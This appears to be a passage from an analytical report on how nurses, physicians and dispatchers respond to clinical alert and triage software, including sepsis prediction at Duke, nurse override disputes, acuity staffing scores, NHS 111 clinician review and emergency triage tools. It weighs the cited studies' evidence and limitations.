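The case for mandatory calls is that without them, one busy or hesitant person can stop the whole process. *A model-based cost-utility analysis of an automated notification system for deteriorating patients* argues that most failures to rescue patients involve relying on individual bedside staff to raise the alarm. Industries with high safety standards avoid this dependence by adding a backup, such as an automatic message to someone who is not at the bedside. A fixed rule also protects junior nurses, who don't have to defend waking a senior doctor if the policy required the call.

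Two before-and-after studies of automatic notification had different results for deaths. *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients* (Subbe, Duller and Bellomo, 2017) covered two ward areas of a British hospital. Notifications to the team rose from 405 to 524, and deaths fell from 173 among 2,139 patients to 147 among 2,263. *Incorporating a real-time automatic alerting system based on electronic medical records* covered surgical wards, where automatic alerts raised team activations from 14.4 to 26.3 per 1,000 admissions, but rates of cardiac arrest and death stayed about the same. Neither study had a concurrent group without the alerts, so other changes at the hospitals could account for either result.

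The case for discretion is that about nine in ten NEWS readings of 7 or more are false alarms. A team that must answer all of them will spend most of its time with patients who don't need it, and may reach a deteriorating patient late. Many repeat visits would be to patients with chronic illness.

A hospital can set different rules for different steps in responding to an alert, as Kaiser does. Once the remote nurse passes on an alert, the rapid response nurse has to assess the patient, but the physician decides on the treatment. This seems the better arrangement where a hospital can afford it, because wrongly deciding that a patient is fine is most dangerous when nobody has examined him, and an unnecessary assessment costs far less than an unnecessary transfer. Escobar and colleagues warn that many hospitals may not be able to copy the system, since Kaiser spreads the cost of its remote nurses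 over 21 hospitals.

Staff can also use their discretion to call the team before the score requires it. At the Illinois veterans' hospital where Gazmuri works, they call for any of 14 warning signs, including "condition of concern", which requires no abnormal reading. The researchers reviewed 182 such calls and calculated that only 10 of the patients would have reached 7 points on NEWS. Of the 58 patients who went to intensive care, 46 would have scored 4 or less.

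These figures understate how well NEWS would have performed, because the researchers counted points only for the signs that prompted the call. If a nurse had called about the breathing rate of the woman with pneumonia, the researchers would have given her at most 3 points instead of 7. The review also doesn't cover patients whom NEWS would have flagged but the nurses missed. Concern was the second most common reason for a call, and two thirds of all calls led to a higher level of care. The other third were manageable at a hospital with about three calls a week.

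## Nurses' authority over alerts and acuity scores

At Kaiser's hospitals, a remote nurse can discard an alert before anyone on the ward hears of it. Duke University Hospital in North Carolina also put a nurse between its sepsis software and the doctors, but gave the nurse less authority. The nurse has to call the emergency physician about every patient the software flags, and only the physician can decide that the patient doesn't need treatment.

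Duke had already tried pop-ups. Sendak, Futoma and colleagues (2019), in *The Human Body is a Black Box*, report that an earlier system produced more than 100 a day for some high-risk patients, and that staff cancelled 86% of them. For the new software, Sepsis Watch, the designers chose nurses from the rapid response team, who work elsewhere in the hospital and do not see the emergency patients. It went live in November 2018 and works as follows:

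1. Every hour, a deep learning model (a large neural network) estimates each adult emergency patient's risk of sepsis. Every five minutes, a separate set of rules checks whether a patient already meets the criteria for sepsis.
2. Patients with a risk score above 60% appear on the nurse's tablet on red cards, and those who already meet the criteria appear on black cards.
3. The nurse telephones the attending physician about each of these patients.
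4. The physician decides whether the patient needs treatment for sepsis, and the nurse moves the card to the matching list.
5. For patients under treatment, the nurse tracks the tests and drugs due within three and six hours and calls the bedside nurse if any are missing.

The score threshold has a positive predictive value of 20%, so a physician who takes five calls about high-risk patients can expect one of those patients to develop sepsis. The number of calls is modest. In *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care*, Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues counted about seven high-risk patients on an average day and another 14 who met the sepsis criteria.

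Making sure that patients get treatment may matter as much as predicting sepsis. Among 1,377 patients who developed sepsis in the department in the six months to August 2018, 90% had a blood culture within three hours, but only 62% had antibiotics by then, and 51% had the culture, antibiotics and a lactate test within three hours. A nurse who calls about a missing antibiotic can help a patient even when staff have already recognised the sepsis.

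### Telephoning the attending physician

*Repairing Innovation*, by Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins, examines how Duke's staff adapted to the software. Elish, an anthropologist, had separate funding for this research, but she also co-authored both of the Duke team's papers. She and Watkins argue that the software disrupted established ways of working and that nurses did most of the "repair work", which institutions tend to overlook and undervalue.

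The first difficulty was rank, because nurses were calling attending physicians to suggest a diagnosis, which the physicians normally make themselves. The nurses worked in another part of the hospital, and the physicians had often never met them. *How an AI tool for fighting hospital deaths actually worked* (Hao, 2023) quotes one nurse who remembered thinking, "We are going to call ED attendings?" Some physicians considered the calls a nuisance, because they were busy with broken bones and psychiatric crises and did not regard sepsis as a problem in their department.

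The nurses also could not explain why the software had flagged a patient. Duke's information sheet for staff states that the model gives no rationale for a high score. Dina Sarro, a Duke nurse, says in *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* that when doctors asked her for a rationale, she had no good answer "because it's based on an algorithm".

The nurses solved this by opening the patient's chart before calling, a step the designers had not planned. They then told the physician about a falling blood pressure or an abnormal lab result instead of giving only a risk category. Although this amounts to reviewing the alert, a nurse who concludes from the chart that the flag is wrong still has to call. Like Kaiser's remote nurses, she sees only the record, so the physician has to make the independent check.

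Nurses learned when to call physicians as well as what to say. They kept track of physicians' schedules and asked the physicians how they were doing to gauge their mood, according to Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair*. Hao reports that the nurses decided to call once a day about several high-risk patients, when the physicians were least busy.

That probably kept physicians willing to listen, but it conflicts with the tool's purpose of detecting sepsis early. If the software flags a patient at 9 a.m. and the nurse calls at 3 p.m., he loses six hours of possible treatment unless someone else noticed he was ill. The committee overseeing Sepsis Watch tracked how long patients waited on the first list, so it could have spotted such delays.

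Sendak and colleagues estimate that the whole project took 8,000 hours of staff time, excluding the work of trainees. In the month before launch, the team spent nearly a dozen hours a week building relationships between the nurses and the emergency department.

### Whether the software or the telephone call helped

Duke's managers told researchers that Sepsis Watch had greatly improved care. Elish and Watkins wondered whether the improvement came from the nurses' calls, which kept sepsis in physicians' minds, rather than from the alerts, according to *Repairing Innovation*, Royer's (2020) summary of their report.

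Duke's registered trial of the system cannot separate the effects of the model, the nurses' calls and the tracking of overdue treatment. It has a single group, according to the trial listing on MedPath, and a before-and-after comparison would measure all three together. Its main outcome is whether patients with sepsis received the recommended tests and treatments. The team considered randomising patients but worried that the small group of trained nurses would apply what they had learned to patients in the comparison group. A hospital could isolate the model's effect by having nurses make regular calls about sepsis with and without its scores.

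*Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tested the model on 205,005 past visits to four emergency departments of Summa Health, a community health system. The model separated septic from non-septic patients well there too, with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.96. A second measure, which roughly averages the PPV over all possible thresholds, was only 0.18 to 0.25, so most flags would still have been false. The study tested only the predictions, and a hospital that buys the model would still have to find nurses to make the calls.

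### The leukemia patient at UC Davis

Unlike Duke's nurses, who had to pass on a warning, Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in Sacramento, had to act on one when an alert indicated that her patient had sepsis. She was sure the alert was wrong because she thought the algorithm had not taken his leukemia into account. She drew his blood anyway, which exposed him to a risk of infection and possibly a higher bill, and the test was negative for sepsis.

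The Wall Street Journal reported the case in June 2023. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI* summarises both sides, which disagree about the rules.

| | Beebe's account | UC Davis's account |
|---|---|---|
| Blood test after a sepsis alert | Required | Recommended |
| Overriding the alert | She needs a physician's approval | She should use her clinical judgement and contact the physician |
| Discipline | Possible if she overrides the alert and is wrong | Only for something "blatantly against standards of care" |

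In both accounts, the nurse calls a doctor. In practice, they differ in what she risks by waiting for an answer or by being wrong. If she isn't sure which account her manager would follow, drawing the blood is safer for her, because a needless test burdens the patient, while she could be blamed for a missed case of sepsis.

Beebe had the skill and bedside knowledge to question the alert, but she did not believe she had the authority to act on her judgement. Her review was therefore nominal, and a database would record it as agreement with the software. University of California Health, which includes UC Davis, says that a clinician remains involved to review AI's accuracy, but Beebe's involvement did not change what happened to the patient.

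The negative test doesn't prove that skipping it would have been wise. Leukemia can distort the white blood cell count, a common sign of infection, but it also leaves patients prone to serious infections, so a doctor might well have ordered the same test. Reporters are also more likely to hear about a nurse who doubted an alert if the nurse was right.

### A protocol for fluids in Nevada

A wrong response to an alert can harm a patient more than a blood test would. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a sepsis flag at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, for an elderly woman with very low blood pressure. The charge nurse told Adam Hart, a nurse helping in the emergency department, to start intravenous fluids. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone, a sign that her kidneys were failing, and warned that the fluid could end up in her lungs.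 The charge nurse told him to start the fluids anyway, and he refused.

A physician overheard them and stepped in. According to Scientific American, the doctor ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding volume. An earlier Manila Bulletin report, *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back*, describes a slow infusion of fluids instead. Either treatment would have avoided the rapid infusion that Hart feared. The hospital would not discuss the case but said that AI "supports, not supersedes" its staff's judgement.

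The software may have been right that the woman had sepsis, but the standard treatment attached to the alert was dangerous for her. A colleague who had not noticed her catheter insisted on it anyway. A nurse in Hart's position therefore needs the right to refuse the treatment even if he accepts the warning. His refusal worked partly because a doctor happened to be within earshot.

Requiring nurses to examine a patient after an alert is easier to defend than requiring them to give fluids, because an unnecessary examination is unlikely to hurt anyone, whereas unnecessary fluids could. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at Kaiser's hospital in Modesto, California, told Scientific American that about half of the alerts from its central monitoring team are false, yet policy requires bedside staff to evaluate every one. If his estimate is right, these alerts are much more accurate than most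 hospital warnings, perhaps because the remote nurses screen them first. The evaluations still take him away from patients he already knows to be in danger.

### Acuity scores and the number of nurses

Nurses have a related dispute with hospitals over software that scores patients' acuity, or how much care they need, and so affects how many nurses are on the ward. The software typically assigns points for items in a patient's record, such as drugs, drains and recent surgery, and converts the total into a category or a number of nursing hours. Managers add up the hours for the ward to plan staffing for the next shift.

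Small errors in each patient's acuity score can add up to a shortage of nurses. Suppose a ward has 20 patients and the software estimates that they need 60 hours of nursing in a 12-hour shift, which is the work of five nurses. If the estimate is 36 minutes too low for each patient, the ward needs another 12 hours of care, or one more nurse.

Nurses say the scores miss work that nobody charts or that the software does not count. Deb Quinto Capistrano, a nurse at Kaiser's San Francisco hospital, teaches patients about their illness from admission on. But she told the magazine of National Nurses United, the largest US union of registered nurses, that Epic's acuity system gives points for this teaching only when a patient is about to be discharged. Like the CONCERN score, an acuity score built from charting could fall when nurses have too many patients.

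Capistrano's example shows that the software leaves out some of nurses' work, but not how much. Discharge teaching might be a good enough proxy for the uncounted work, or the software might give too much credit for other tasks. To find out, a hospital could have observers time nurses' work for a large sample of patients and compare the totals with the scores. The observers should not work for the software's maker, the hospital's budget office or the union.

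There is a reasonable case for acuity scores, because a fixed nurse-to-patient ratio gives the same staffing to a man waiting for a lift home as to one who needs turning every two hours. Without a common measure, extra nurses may also go to whichever ward complains most effectively. According to 404 Media, Kaiser's general reply to nurses protesting about its technology was that "AI tools don't make medical decisions". That does not answer the complaint about acuity scores, since the number of nurses on a shift is a management decision rather than a medical one.

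California's hospital regulations limit a nurse on a general medical or surgical ward to five patients and require hospitals to add staff when their patient classification system, the regulations' term for acuity scoring, shows a greater need. A committee must review every year whether the system measures patients' needs accurately, and at least half of its members must be nurses who provide direct care. Nurses can use that committee to challenge the scoring method, but it is much less useful for disputing a patient's score during a shift.

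### What the union's surveys show

National Nurses United asked 1,042 registered nurses about AI in patient care and staffing. About 250 of them (24%) said AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were not in patients' best interest. Of that group, 17% said they could override the algorithm, 34% said they needed permission from a physician or supervisor, and 31% said they could not override it at all, according to Becker's Hospital Review.

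About 16% of everyone surveyed had therefore disagreed with an algorithm and been unable to override it on their own authority, so Beebe's complaint is not unique. The survey recorded what nurses believed about the choice, and nobody checked the charts to see how often they were right. The UC Davis dispute also suggests that some nurses think they may not override an alert when their hospital would say they can.

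Firth's *Nurses Don't Trust Employers To Safely Implement AI Tools* reports a larger union survey of more than 2,300 nurses, in which 60% disagreed that their employer would put patient safety first when introducing AI. The question measured trust in employers, which disputes over pay and staffing could also affect. The union campaigns on the issue, and its members may not be typical of American nurses.

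Nurses can also defer to software even when nobody forces them to. Jeff Breslin, who trains nurses at Sparrow Hospital in Michigan, has noticed that newer nurses often trust the algorithm over their own observations. At Duke, Sendak and colleagues found that staff may have trusted the model too much at first and adjusted later. A right to override alerts does little for nurses with automation bias, because they see no reason to use it.

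### Nurse-facing alerts with measured results

A large children's health system tried a process that gives nurses more influence than a phone call does. When a child's sepsis score crossed the threshold in either of two emergency departments, a pop-up interrupted the nurse and prompted clinicians to call a sepsis huddle, a quick team meeting about the patient. Nurses could raise any doubts there, before treatment began.

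*Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) compared visits before and after the change:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency visits | 268,102 | 331,061 |
| Sepsis cases | 741 (0.28%) | 1,114 (0.34%) |
| Average time to first antibiotic | 112 minutes | 102 minutes |
| Deaths within 30 days | 45 (6.1%) | 52 (4.7%) |

Children also received their first rapid dose of fluid about 17 minutes sooner. The change in antibiotic timing was borderline statistically significant, and the fall in deaths could be due to chance. The model performed worse than its vendor had reported. Sepsis diagnoses became more common, so the later group may have included milder cases. Faster fluids are a more believable benefit, but the study can't show whether they resulted from the score or the huddle.

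UC San Diego tested a nurse-facing alert called COMPOSER on adults. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* covered 6,217 patients with sepsis in two emergency departments. According to HealthDay's *AI Model for Early Prediction of Sepsis Improves Outcomes*, the hospital death rate was 1.9 percentage points lower with the alert, a 17% relative reduction, and the share of patients who received all the recommended care rose by 5 percentage points.

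Brooks reports that the comparison covered 705 days before the alert and only 145 days with it. The earlier period began in January 2021, during a severe wave of COVID-19, so some of the fall in deaths could be due to the pandemic easing. The researchers used causal inference methods to adjust for such differences, but they had no comparison hospital running without the alert at the same time.

### Worry as a reason to call

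Nurses can also raise the alarm when no software has done so. *Nurse worry as a trigger for rapid response team activation improving outcomes* (Gentil, Nascimento and colleagues, 2025) examined 4,634 calls to the rapid response team at a private hospital in São Paulo, where nurses may call on the basis of worry alone.

| Reason for the call | Calls | Patients moved to intensive care |
|---|---|---|
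| Abnormal vital signs only | 1,574 | 50% |
| Nurse's worry only | 1,263 | 40% |
| Both | 1,797 | 37% |

The researchers suggest that worried nurses called earlier, which spared some patients a stay in intensive care. The figures also fit a simpler explanation, that patients with normal vital signs were less ill. This accounts less well for the low rate among patients with both reasons, though nurses may have routinely recorded worry alongside a mildly abnormal reading. Gentil and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot establish cause.

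The study is better evidence that the calls were not frivolous. Of the patients whose nurse called only out of worry, two in five went to intensive care and 55% had lab tests. Six hours before the call, only 4.4% of them had an early warning score above 5, which the researchers treated as high risk. Their scores might have risen by the time of the call, and the study leaves out patients who deteriorated without worrying anyone. Even so, a hospital that allowed calls only for high scores would presumably have reached many of these patients later.

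### Contracts and strikes

Nurses' unions have won some say over which devices a hospital introduces. In 2023, UC Davis's bone marrow transplant unit began trying out the BioButton, a chest-worn sensor that tracks heart rate, temperature and breathing. Before the trial, Beebe, who is also a union representative, asked for a formal discussion with management, as the union's contract allowed. She says management had few clear answers about how quickly nurses had to respond to the device's alerts.

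The hospital dropped the device after about a year. Beebe told Scientific American that nurses had noticed the sickest patients' problems much faster than the sensor did. UC Davis said the alerts offered no clear advantage over its existing monitors, which had stayed in use during the pilot. The nurses' contract got them a meeting, but the hospital seems to have based its decision on the side-by-side comparison.

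Nurses in New York have argued more about money. In November 2025, members of the state nurses' association told a City Council committee that large private hospitals were spending on executives and AI projects while wards lacked nurses. In January 2026, 15,000 nurses in the city went on strike for safer staffing and workplace protections. More nurses on a ward would also give each nurse more time to check alerts, whatever the rules on overriding them.

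A nurse's right to discuss a device before it arrives does not include a right to override its alerts. A contract clause or law granting that right would have to settle the points on which Beebe and UC Davis disagree, especially whether the hospital can punish a nurse for a reasonable judgement that turned out to be wrong. Without protection from such punishment, a nurse who is allowed to override an alert still has good reason to follow it.

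Hospitals can reasonably object to letting one nurse dismiss a sepsis alert outright, because a wrong dismissal can leave a patient untreated for hours. At Johns Hopkins, physicians and other providers dismissed 29% of correct alerts. Hospitals could instead give nurses a narrower right to withhold treatment they think is harmful, while requiring them to call a physician, who must examine the patient promptly. Hart could have refused under this rule without needing a doctor to overhear him.

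## Triage by telephone, in emergency departments and online

A ward nurse who doubts an alert can go and look at the patient, but someone who answers an emergency call can only ask questions, often with a frightened caller and a minute or two to decide. Triage means sorting patients by urgency. Under-triage ranks a patient as less urgent than the case warrants, which harms that patient by delaying treatment. Over-triage ranks a patient as too urgent, and it mostly harms other people, who wait longer for an ambulance or a bed.

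### A model that listened to emergency calls in Copenhagen

A caller reporting a cardiac arrest needs to start chest compressions before the ambulance arrives, but the dispatcher can't tell them to until she recognises the arrest. Copenhagen's emergency service takes about 130,000 calls a year and employs nurses and paramedics as dispatchers. In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) tested a model there that analysed calls as dispatchers handled them.

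The software turned speech into text and recalculated the probability of cardiac arrest every second from everything said so far. When the probability crossed a threshold, a conspicuous alert appeared on the dispatcher's main screen. She could ignore it or immediately send an ambulance and a vehicle with a physician on board. The software gave no explanation of how it reached a prediction, according to *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*

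Over 16 months the model processed 169,049 calls, of which 1,110 concerned a confirmed cardiac arrest that no ambulance crew had witnessed. The model found more arrests than the dispatchers did, but it also raised many more false alarms.

| | Model | Dispatchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 85.0% | 77.5% |
| Specificity | 97.4% | 99.6% |
| Positive predictive value | 17.8% | 55.8% |

The trial randomised only calls that the model had flagged. The software showed the alert in half of them and recorded but hid it in the other half. The researchers then removed the false alerts and some other calls, such as those where somebody had already begun resuscitation, which left 654 confirmed arrests.

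Dispatchers recognised 296 of 318 arrests (93.1%) when they saw the alert and 304 of 336 (90.5%) when they did not. This difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.15). Recognition took about 1.7 minutes in both groups. Dispatchers began resuscitation instructions in 64.8% of calls with a visible alert and 61.9% of calls without one.

### Why the alerts made so little difference

The alerts could have improved recognition only slightly, because dispatchers who did not see them still recognised 90.5% of the arrests that the model had flagged, compared with 77.5% of all arrests. The excluded calls may explain part of that gap, but the model seems to have detected mostly arrests that dispatchers could detect too.

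Even if dispatchers had obeyed every alert, recognition could have risen by only 9.5 percentage points, from 90.5% to 100%. The researchers had planned the trial around a larger difference of 10 points, the gap between the model and dispatchers in their earlier study. They also ended up with 654 calls instead of the planned 712. The observed difference of 2.6 points would mean about eight more arrests recognised among 318, or roughly a quarter of those that dispatchers would otherwise have missed. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from 2 points worse to 7 points better, so a useful benefit remains possible.

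Dispatchers also didn't act immediately when an alert appeared. On average, they recognised the arrest 20 seconds after an alert they could see and 22 seconds after one that was hidden from them. They seem to have kept questioning the caller until they were convinced themselves.

They had some reason to, since about 82% of the alerts were false and an alert gave dispatchers no evidence they had not already heard. The number of alerts is a less likely explanation, because the 2,581 calls assigned to visible alerts amount to about five a day for the whole dispatch centre. Blomberg and colleagues think they should have given dispatchers more training. They also note that dispatchers handled calls in both groups and may have learned from the visible alerts, which would have helped them on calls where the alert stayed hidden.

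If dispatchers had followed every alert, they would have recognised another 54 cardiac arrests across both groups. They would also have sent 1,519 more ambulances on emergency runs, an increase of 2.7%, or about 28 for each additional arrest recognised. Whether this would be worthwhile depends on how many of the 54 patients would have survived and who would have waited for those ambulances, neither of which the trial measured. A rule requiring fewer extra ambulances would be to have dispatchers ask again, after each alert, whether the patient is breathing normally, so that they base their decision on new information from the caller.

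The trial also can't show what happens when the model gives no alert. The model missed about 166 of the 1,110 cardiac arrests, and those calls never entered the trial. A dispatcher who had learned to expect an alert might be slower to suspect an arrest without one.

### The second look at NHS 111

NHS 111, England's telephone line for urgent problems that aren't life-threatening, uses clinicians to check decisions that someone else has made with software. It answered 18.6 million calls in the year to March 2026, according to NHS England's *NHS 111 and Integrated Urgent Care 2025/26* (2026). A call handler, usually without clinical training, asks questions from a program called NHS Pathways. The answers lead to an outcome such as an ambulance, an emergency department, a GP (family doctor) or self-care at home. In June 2026, the median time from the start of triage to the end of the advice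 was 320 seconds, according to NHS Pathways (2026), the service behind the software.

Clinicians assessed 45% of triaged calls in 2025/26. After such an assessment, 12% of outcomes were for an ambulance and 7% were for a major emergency department.

The designers made the software cautious because a call handler can't judge when a worrying answer has a harmless explanation. In late 2014, the service in Cambridgeshire and Peterborough tested how often a doctor would agree with the software's recommendation of an emergency department. Four experienced GPs took turns in the call centre and rang patients back when the software made that recommendation, often with the medical record open (Anderson and Roland, 2015, *Potential for advice from doctors to reduce the number of patients referred*).

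The GPs reviewed 1,474 such calls and still recommended the emergency department in only 400 (27.1%). They sent 665 patients to an out-of-hours clinic or minor injuries unit and advised the other 409 to look after themselves or do something else. The GPs' shifts cost £41,416, and Anderson and Roland estimate that the emergency departments could have saved £52,528. That estimate assumes patients followed the advice and leaves out what the clinics spent on seeing them instead.

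Routine clinician review mostly covers less urgent callers. Call handlers send the clearest emergencies directly to an ambulance or emergency department and pass about half of all calls to an urgent care provider, where a clinician, usually a nurse, rings back and triages the patient again. Sexton, Atherton and colleagues (2023), in *Clinician-led secondary triage in England's urgent care delivery*, compared the first and second triage results for 98,946 calls. Clinicians lowered the urgency in 74%, raised it in 12% and left it unchanged in 15%. They downgraded 92% of the calls first triaged as "care within one hour", and 17% of the calls in that category ended as self-care. They reclassified 2% of all calls in the study as emergencies.

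This review clearly changes outcomes, but some of the change may come from the software. The clinicians used a different program, Odyssey, so a disagreement could reflect different questions as well as better judgement. Clinicians also varied widely in how likely they were to choose an urgent outcome, even though they all used Odyssey. Those near the top of the range had 55 times the odds of those near the bottom, after adjustment for symptoms, age and other features of the call.

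The evidence on ambulances is less direct. Lewis, Simpson and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical advisors at NHS 111 improve accuracy for paediatric patients*, studied 972,221 calls about children in Yorkshire and the Humber between 2014 and 2017. Calls led to an ambulance 5.3% of the time when call handlers acted alone and 2.4% of the time when a clinician was involved. After adjustment, the odds of an ambulance were half as high with a clinician involved. But call handlers chose which calls to pass on, so the children in the two groups may have differed in ways that the adjustment did not cover.

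In a separate scheme, clinicians check "category 2" 999 emergency calls, the second most urgent kind. HSJ, a health-service magazine, reported that a pilot had cut ambulance journeys by 4% with no adverse incidents, according to NHS England. Three ambulance trusts sent the first available ambulance while the clinician was still checking the call, but West Midlands held some ambulances back for up to 23 minutes for the check. A slow or mistaken check harms a patient much less if an ambulance is already on its way. The lack of reported incidents is weak evidence of safety, because a later death or disability counts as an incident only if somebody connects it with the cancelled ambulance.

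### Whether the downgrades were safe

Anderson and Roland did not know what happened to the patients the GPs diverted. To find out how such patients fare, Sexton, Grimley and colleagues linked the 98,946 calls from the earlier comparison to hospital records for the 24 hours after the clinician's triage (*Safety and accuracy of digitally supported primary and secondary urgent care*, 2025).

| | Call handler | Clinician |
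|---|---|---|
| Calls set at "care within two hours" or faster | 70,428 | 19,984 |
| Of those patients, share who went to an emergency department | 20.8% | 46.0% |
| Of those patients, share admitted to hospital | 9.2% | 18.0% |
| Of all patients later admitted, share set at six hours or faster | 94.1% | 81.5% |

The clinicians removed about 50,000 calls from the two-hour category. Their urgent ratings also predicted hospital use better than the call handlers' ratings did, but that comparison favours the clinicians. Patients often go to hospital when a nurse tells them to, so attendance partly measures whether they followed the advice. Most patients never acted on the call handler's rating, because the nurse's advice replaced it.

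The last row shows the drawback of the clinicians' review, which left about 1,000 more of the 7,931 patients later admitted to hospital with a rating slower than six hours. Emergency staff later judged 3,003 patients to need immediate or very urgent care. The call handlers had rated 52.5% of these patients at one hour or faster, while the clinicians had rated only 23.2% that fast.

Sexton and colleagues report potential under-triage in 1.7% of calls and conclude that clinicians generally lower the urgency without risking patients' safety. The 1.7% is a share of all calls, and most callers never needed a hospital. Among patients who were admitted, clinicians had rated 18.6% as non-urgent. Managers can use the 1.7% to judge how often the service may have made this mistake, but the 18.6% is more relevant to a seriously ill patient.

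Neither figure counts confirmed mistakes. Hospitals discharged 63% of these admitted patients within a day, and some had come in for planned treatment. Others may have got worse after the call and gone to hospital because the nurse had told them what to watch for. But the count would miss a patient who died at home without reaching a hospital.

The risk depended more on the clinician than on the patient. Among patients later admitted to hospital, the odds of having received a non-urgent rating were about 16 times as high with clinicians near the top of the range as with those near the bottom. The odds were 66% higher in calls under five minutes than in calls of 10 to 15 minutes, and 71% higher after midnight than in the afternoon. Sexton and colleagues suggest that clinicians may not complete the software's questions in short calls. A service can measure each clinician's ratings, call lengths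 and call times, so it can act on more than the average.

The study of children is more reassuring. Clinicians advised care at home in 31% of their calls, compared with 0.9% for call handlers alone. This could have meant sending home more seriously ill children, but the children they advised to stay at home were less likely to turn up at an emergency department. Those who did were not significantly more likely to be admitted, although the confidence interval allows for odds up to 80% higher. Clinician review therefore seems safe for most callers, but much less consistent than a single average suggests.

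### Suggested levels in the emergency department

When a patient reaches an emergency department in the United States, a nurse usually triages them again in person. The level 3 that the nurse confirmed at the start of this report comes from the Emergency Severity Index, which has five levels. Level 1 is for patients in immediate danger of dying, and level 2 is for others who should not wait. For everyone else, the nurse predicts how many kinds of tests and treatment the patient will need, and assigns level 3 for two or more, level 4 for one and level 5 for none.

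The scale relies heavily on judgement. Vital signs are its only objective data, and its lower levels take little account of the risk that a patient will get worse, according to ACEP Now's *Data driven approach yields new approach for emergency department triage* (2023). A patient who needs blood tests and a scan gets level 3, and one who needs only stitches gets level 4, but a patient given level 3 may also be having an early heart attack. Nurses differ in experience, and a first impression that a patient looks stable can bias everything that follows, according to *Evaluating Large Language Model‐Assisted Emergency Triage*.

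AI tools for this step typically use the patient's complaint, vital signs and history to estimate the risk of outcomes such as admission or intensive care, then convert that risk into a suggested level. The tool and the nurse will inevitably disagree about some patients because the tool and the scale measure different things. If the tool suggests level 4 for a patient who needs three tests but is in little danger, a nurse who enters level 3 has followed the scale correctly.

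Agreement between nurse and software is therefore as ambiguous as an override rate, especially when the nurse sees the software's suggestion before choosing. A hospital could ask nurses to enter their own triage level before seeing the software's on a sample of visits, then check later which patients needed urgent treatment.

A study at the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York collected triage nurses' predictions of whether each of 46,912 visits would end in admission, separately from a model's predictions. The model had higher sensitivity than the nurses (70.8% compared with 64.8%) and higher overall accuracy (85.4% compared with 81.6%). Combining the nurses' predictions with the model's did not improve on the model alone, according to Epocrates, a medical reference service that summarised the study.

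This result casts some doubt on the idea that a nurse's view of the patient will correct the software. On average, the nurse's view did not help the model predict who would be admitted. But many admissions are neither sudden nor urgent, and an average over nearly 47,000 visits could hide the few patients whose appearance alerted the nurse. A study would have to look for those patients specifically.

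Hospitals have little evidence on how such tools affect patients. *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments*, a 2025 systematic review, included only six studies, with between 146 and 22,272 patients each. Some were observational studies and others were reports on building a system, and the tools ranged from speech recognition for taking notes to neural networks that predict urgency. Levin et al. (2026) have since published an economic model for one commercial tool, TriageGO, and other hospitals can adapt the model to their own circumstances. Several of the researchers work for the parent company of the tool's vendor. Their model addresses efficiency, and a hospital could save money by moving patients through faster even if its nurses caught none of the tool's wrong suggestions.

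Waiting times also need careful interpretation. Suppose a tool moves 20 patients from level 3 to level 2, and five of them needed the higher priority. Those five get treatment sooner, but the other 15 also overtake everyone left at level 3. The average wait at level 2 might rise because more patients are assigned to it. To judge the change, a hospital would have to measure how long patients who turned out to be seriously ill had waited, whatever level they were given.

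### Request forms in general practice

In England, patients increasingly ask for a GP appointment by filling in an online form. Practices received about 2.7 million of these requests in October 2023 and 8.3 million in October 2025, according to *AI Triage in Primary Care* (2026). A typical form asks structured questions, and certain "red flag" answers, such as crushing chest pain, stop the request and direct the patient to emergency care. Practices can deal with the remaining requests in several ways:

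- A GP or nurse reads every request and decides how soon the patient needs an appointment.
- A receptionist sorts the requests with the help of rules and asks a clinician about the doubtful ones.
- Software sorts the requests and assigns the routine ones to a slot, while a clinician reads those marked urgent.

*Healthcare leaders' experiences of implementing artificial intelligence for medical history-taking and triage* describes the use of AI in public clinics in four Swedish regions. The patient explains the problem in an automated chat, and the software chooses each question based on earlier answers. It then gives staff a report with the symptoms, the suggested urgency and a list of possible diagnoses. A clinician makes the final decision about the patient's care in every case, but sees the software's opinion alongside the symptoms, which leaves room for automation bias.

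Other systems route patients before any clinician is involved. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* notes that evaluations of triage tools have repeatedly relied on vignettes, which are short invented cases with a known correct answer. Vignettes are useful for comparing programs because every program receives the same facts. However, they don't show how a tool handles a real patient who forgets to mention a symptom, ticks the wrong box or plays down the pain, because the case writer decides what the patient says. The same review found that earlier reviews had not focused on safety in primary care or on whether the tools work equally well for different groups of patients.

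*AI Triage in Primary Care* cites a review which found that younger, richer and better educated patients used internet consultations more. A triage tool tested mainly on these patients' requests might do worse with an older patient who types only a few words.

NHS 111 also has an online version, in which patients answer the questions themselves. It uses a version of the same software without a call handler, according to *Emergency department staff views of NHS 111 First*. Call handlers have no clinical training, but they can hear when a caller is gasping for breath. Patients completed 746,009 online assessments in June 2026, compared with 1.6 million triaged telephone calls.

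### Requests that no clinician reads

A practice that reviews only the requests its software marks as urgent can correct over-triage but not under-triage. Suppose it receives 1,000 requests a week, 20 of them from patients who need same-day care. The software marks 100 requests as urgent, including 16 of those 20. A GP reads the 100 and correctly moves the other 84 to routine appointments. The remaining four patients who need same-day care are still waiting for routine appointments, because the GP never saw their requests.

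If she read all 1,000 requests and spotted three of the remaining four patients, the practice would find 19 of the 20. At a minute each, the extra 900 requests would take 15 hours a week. She could instead read a random tenth of those 900, but that would turn up one of the missed patients about every two and a half weeks. A practice would need months of such checks to estimate how often its software wrongly reassures people.

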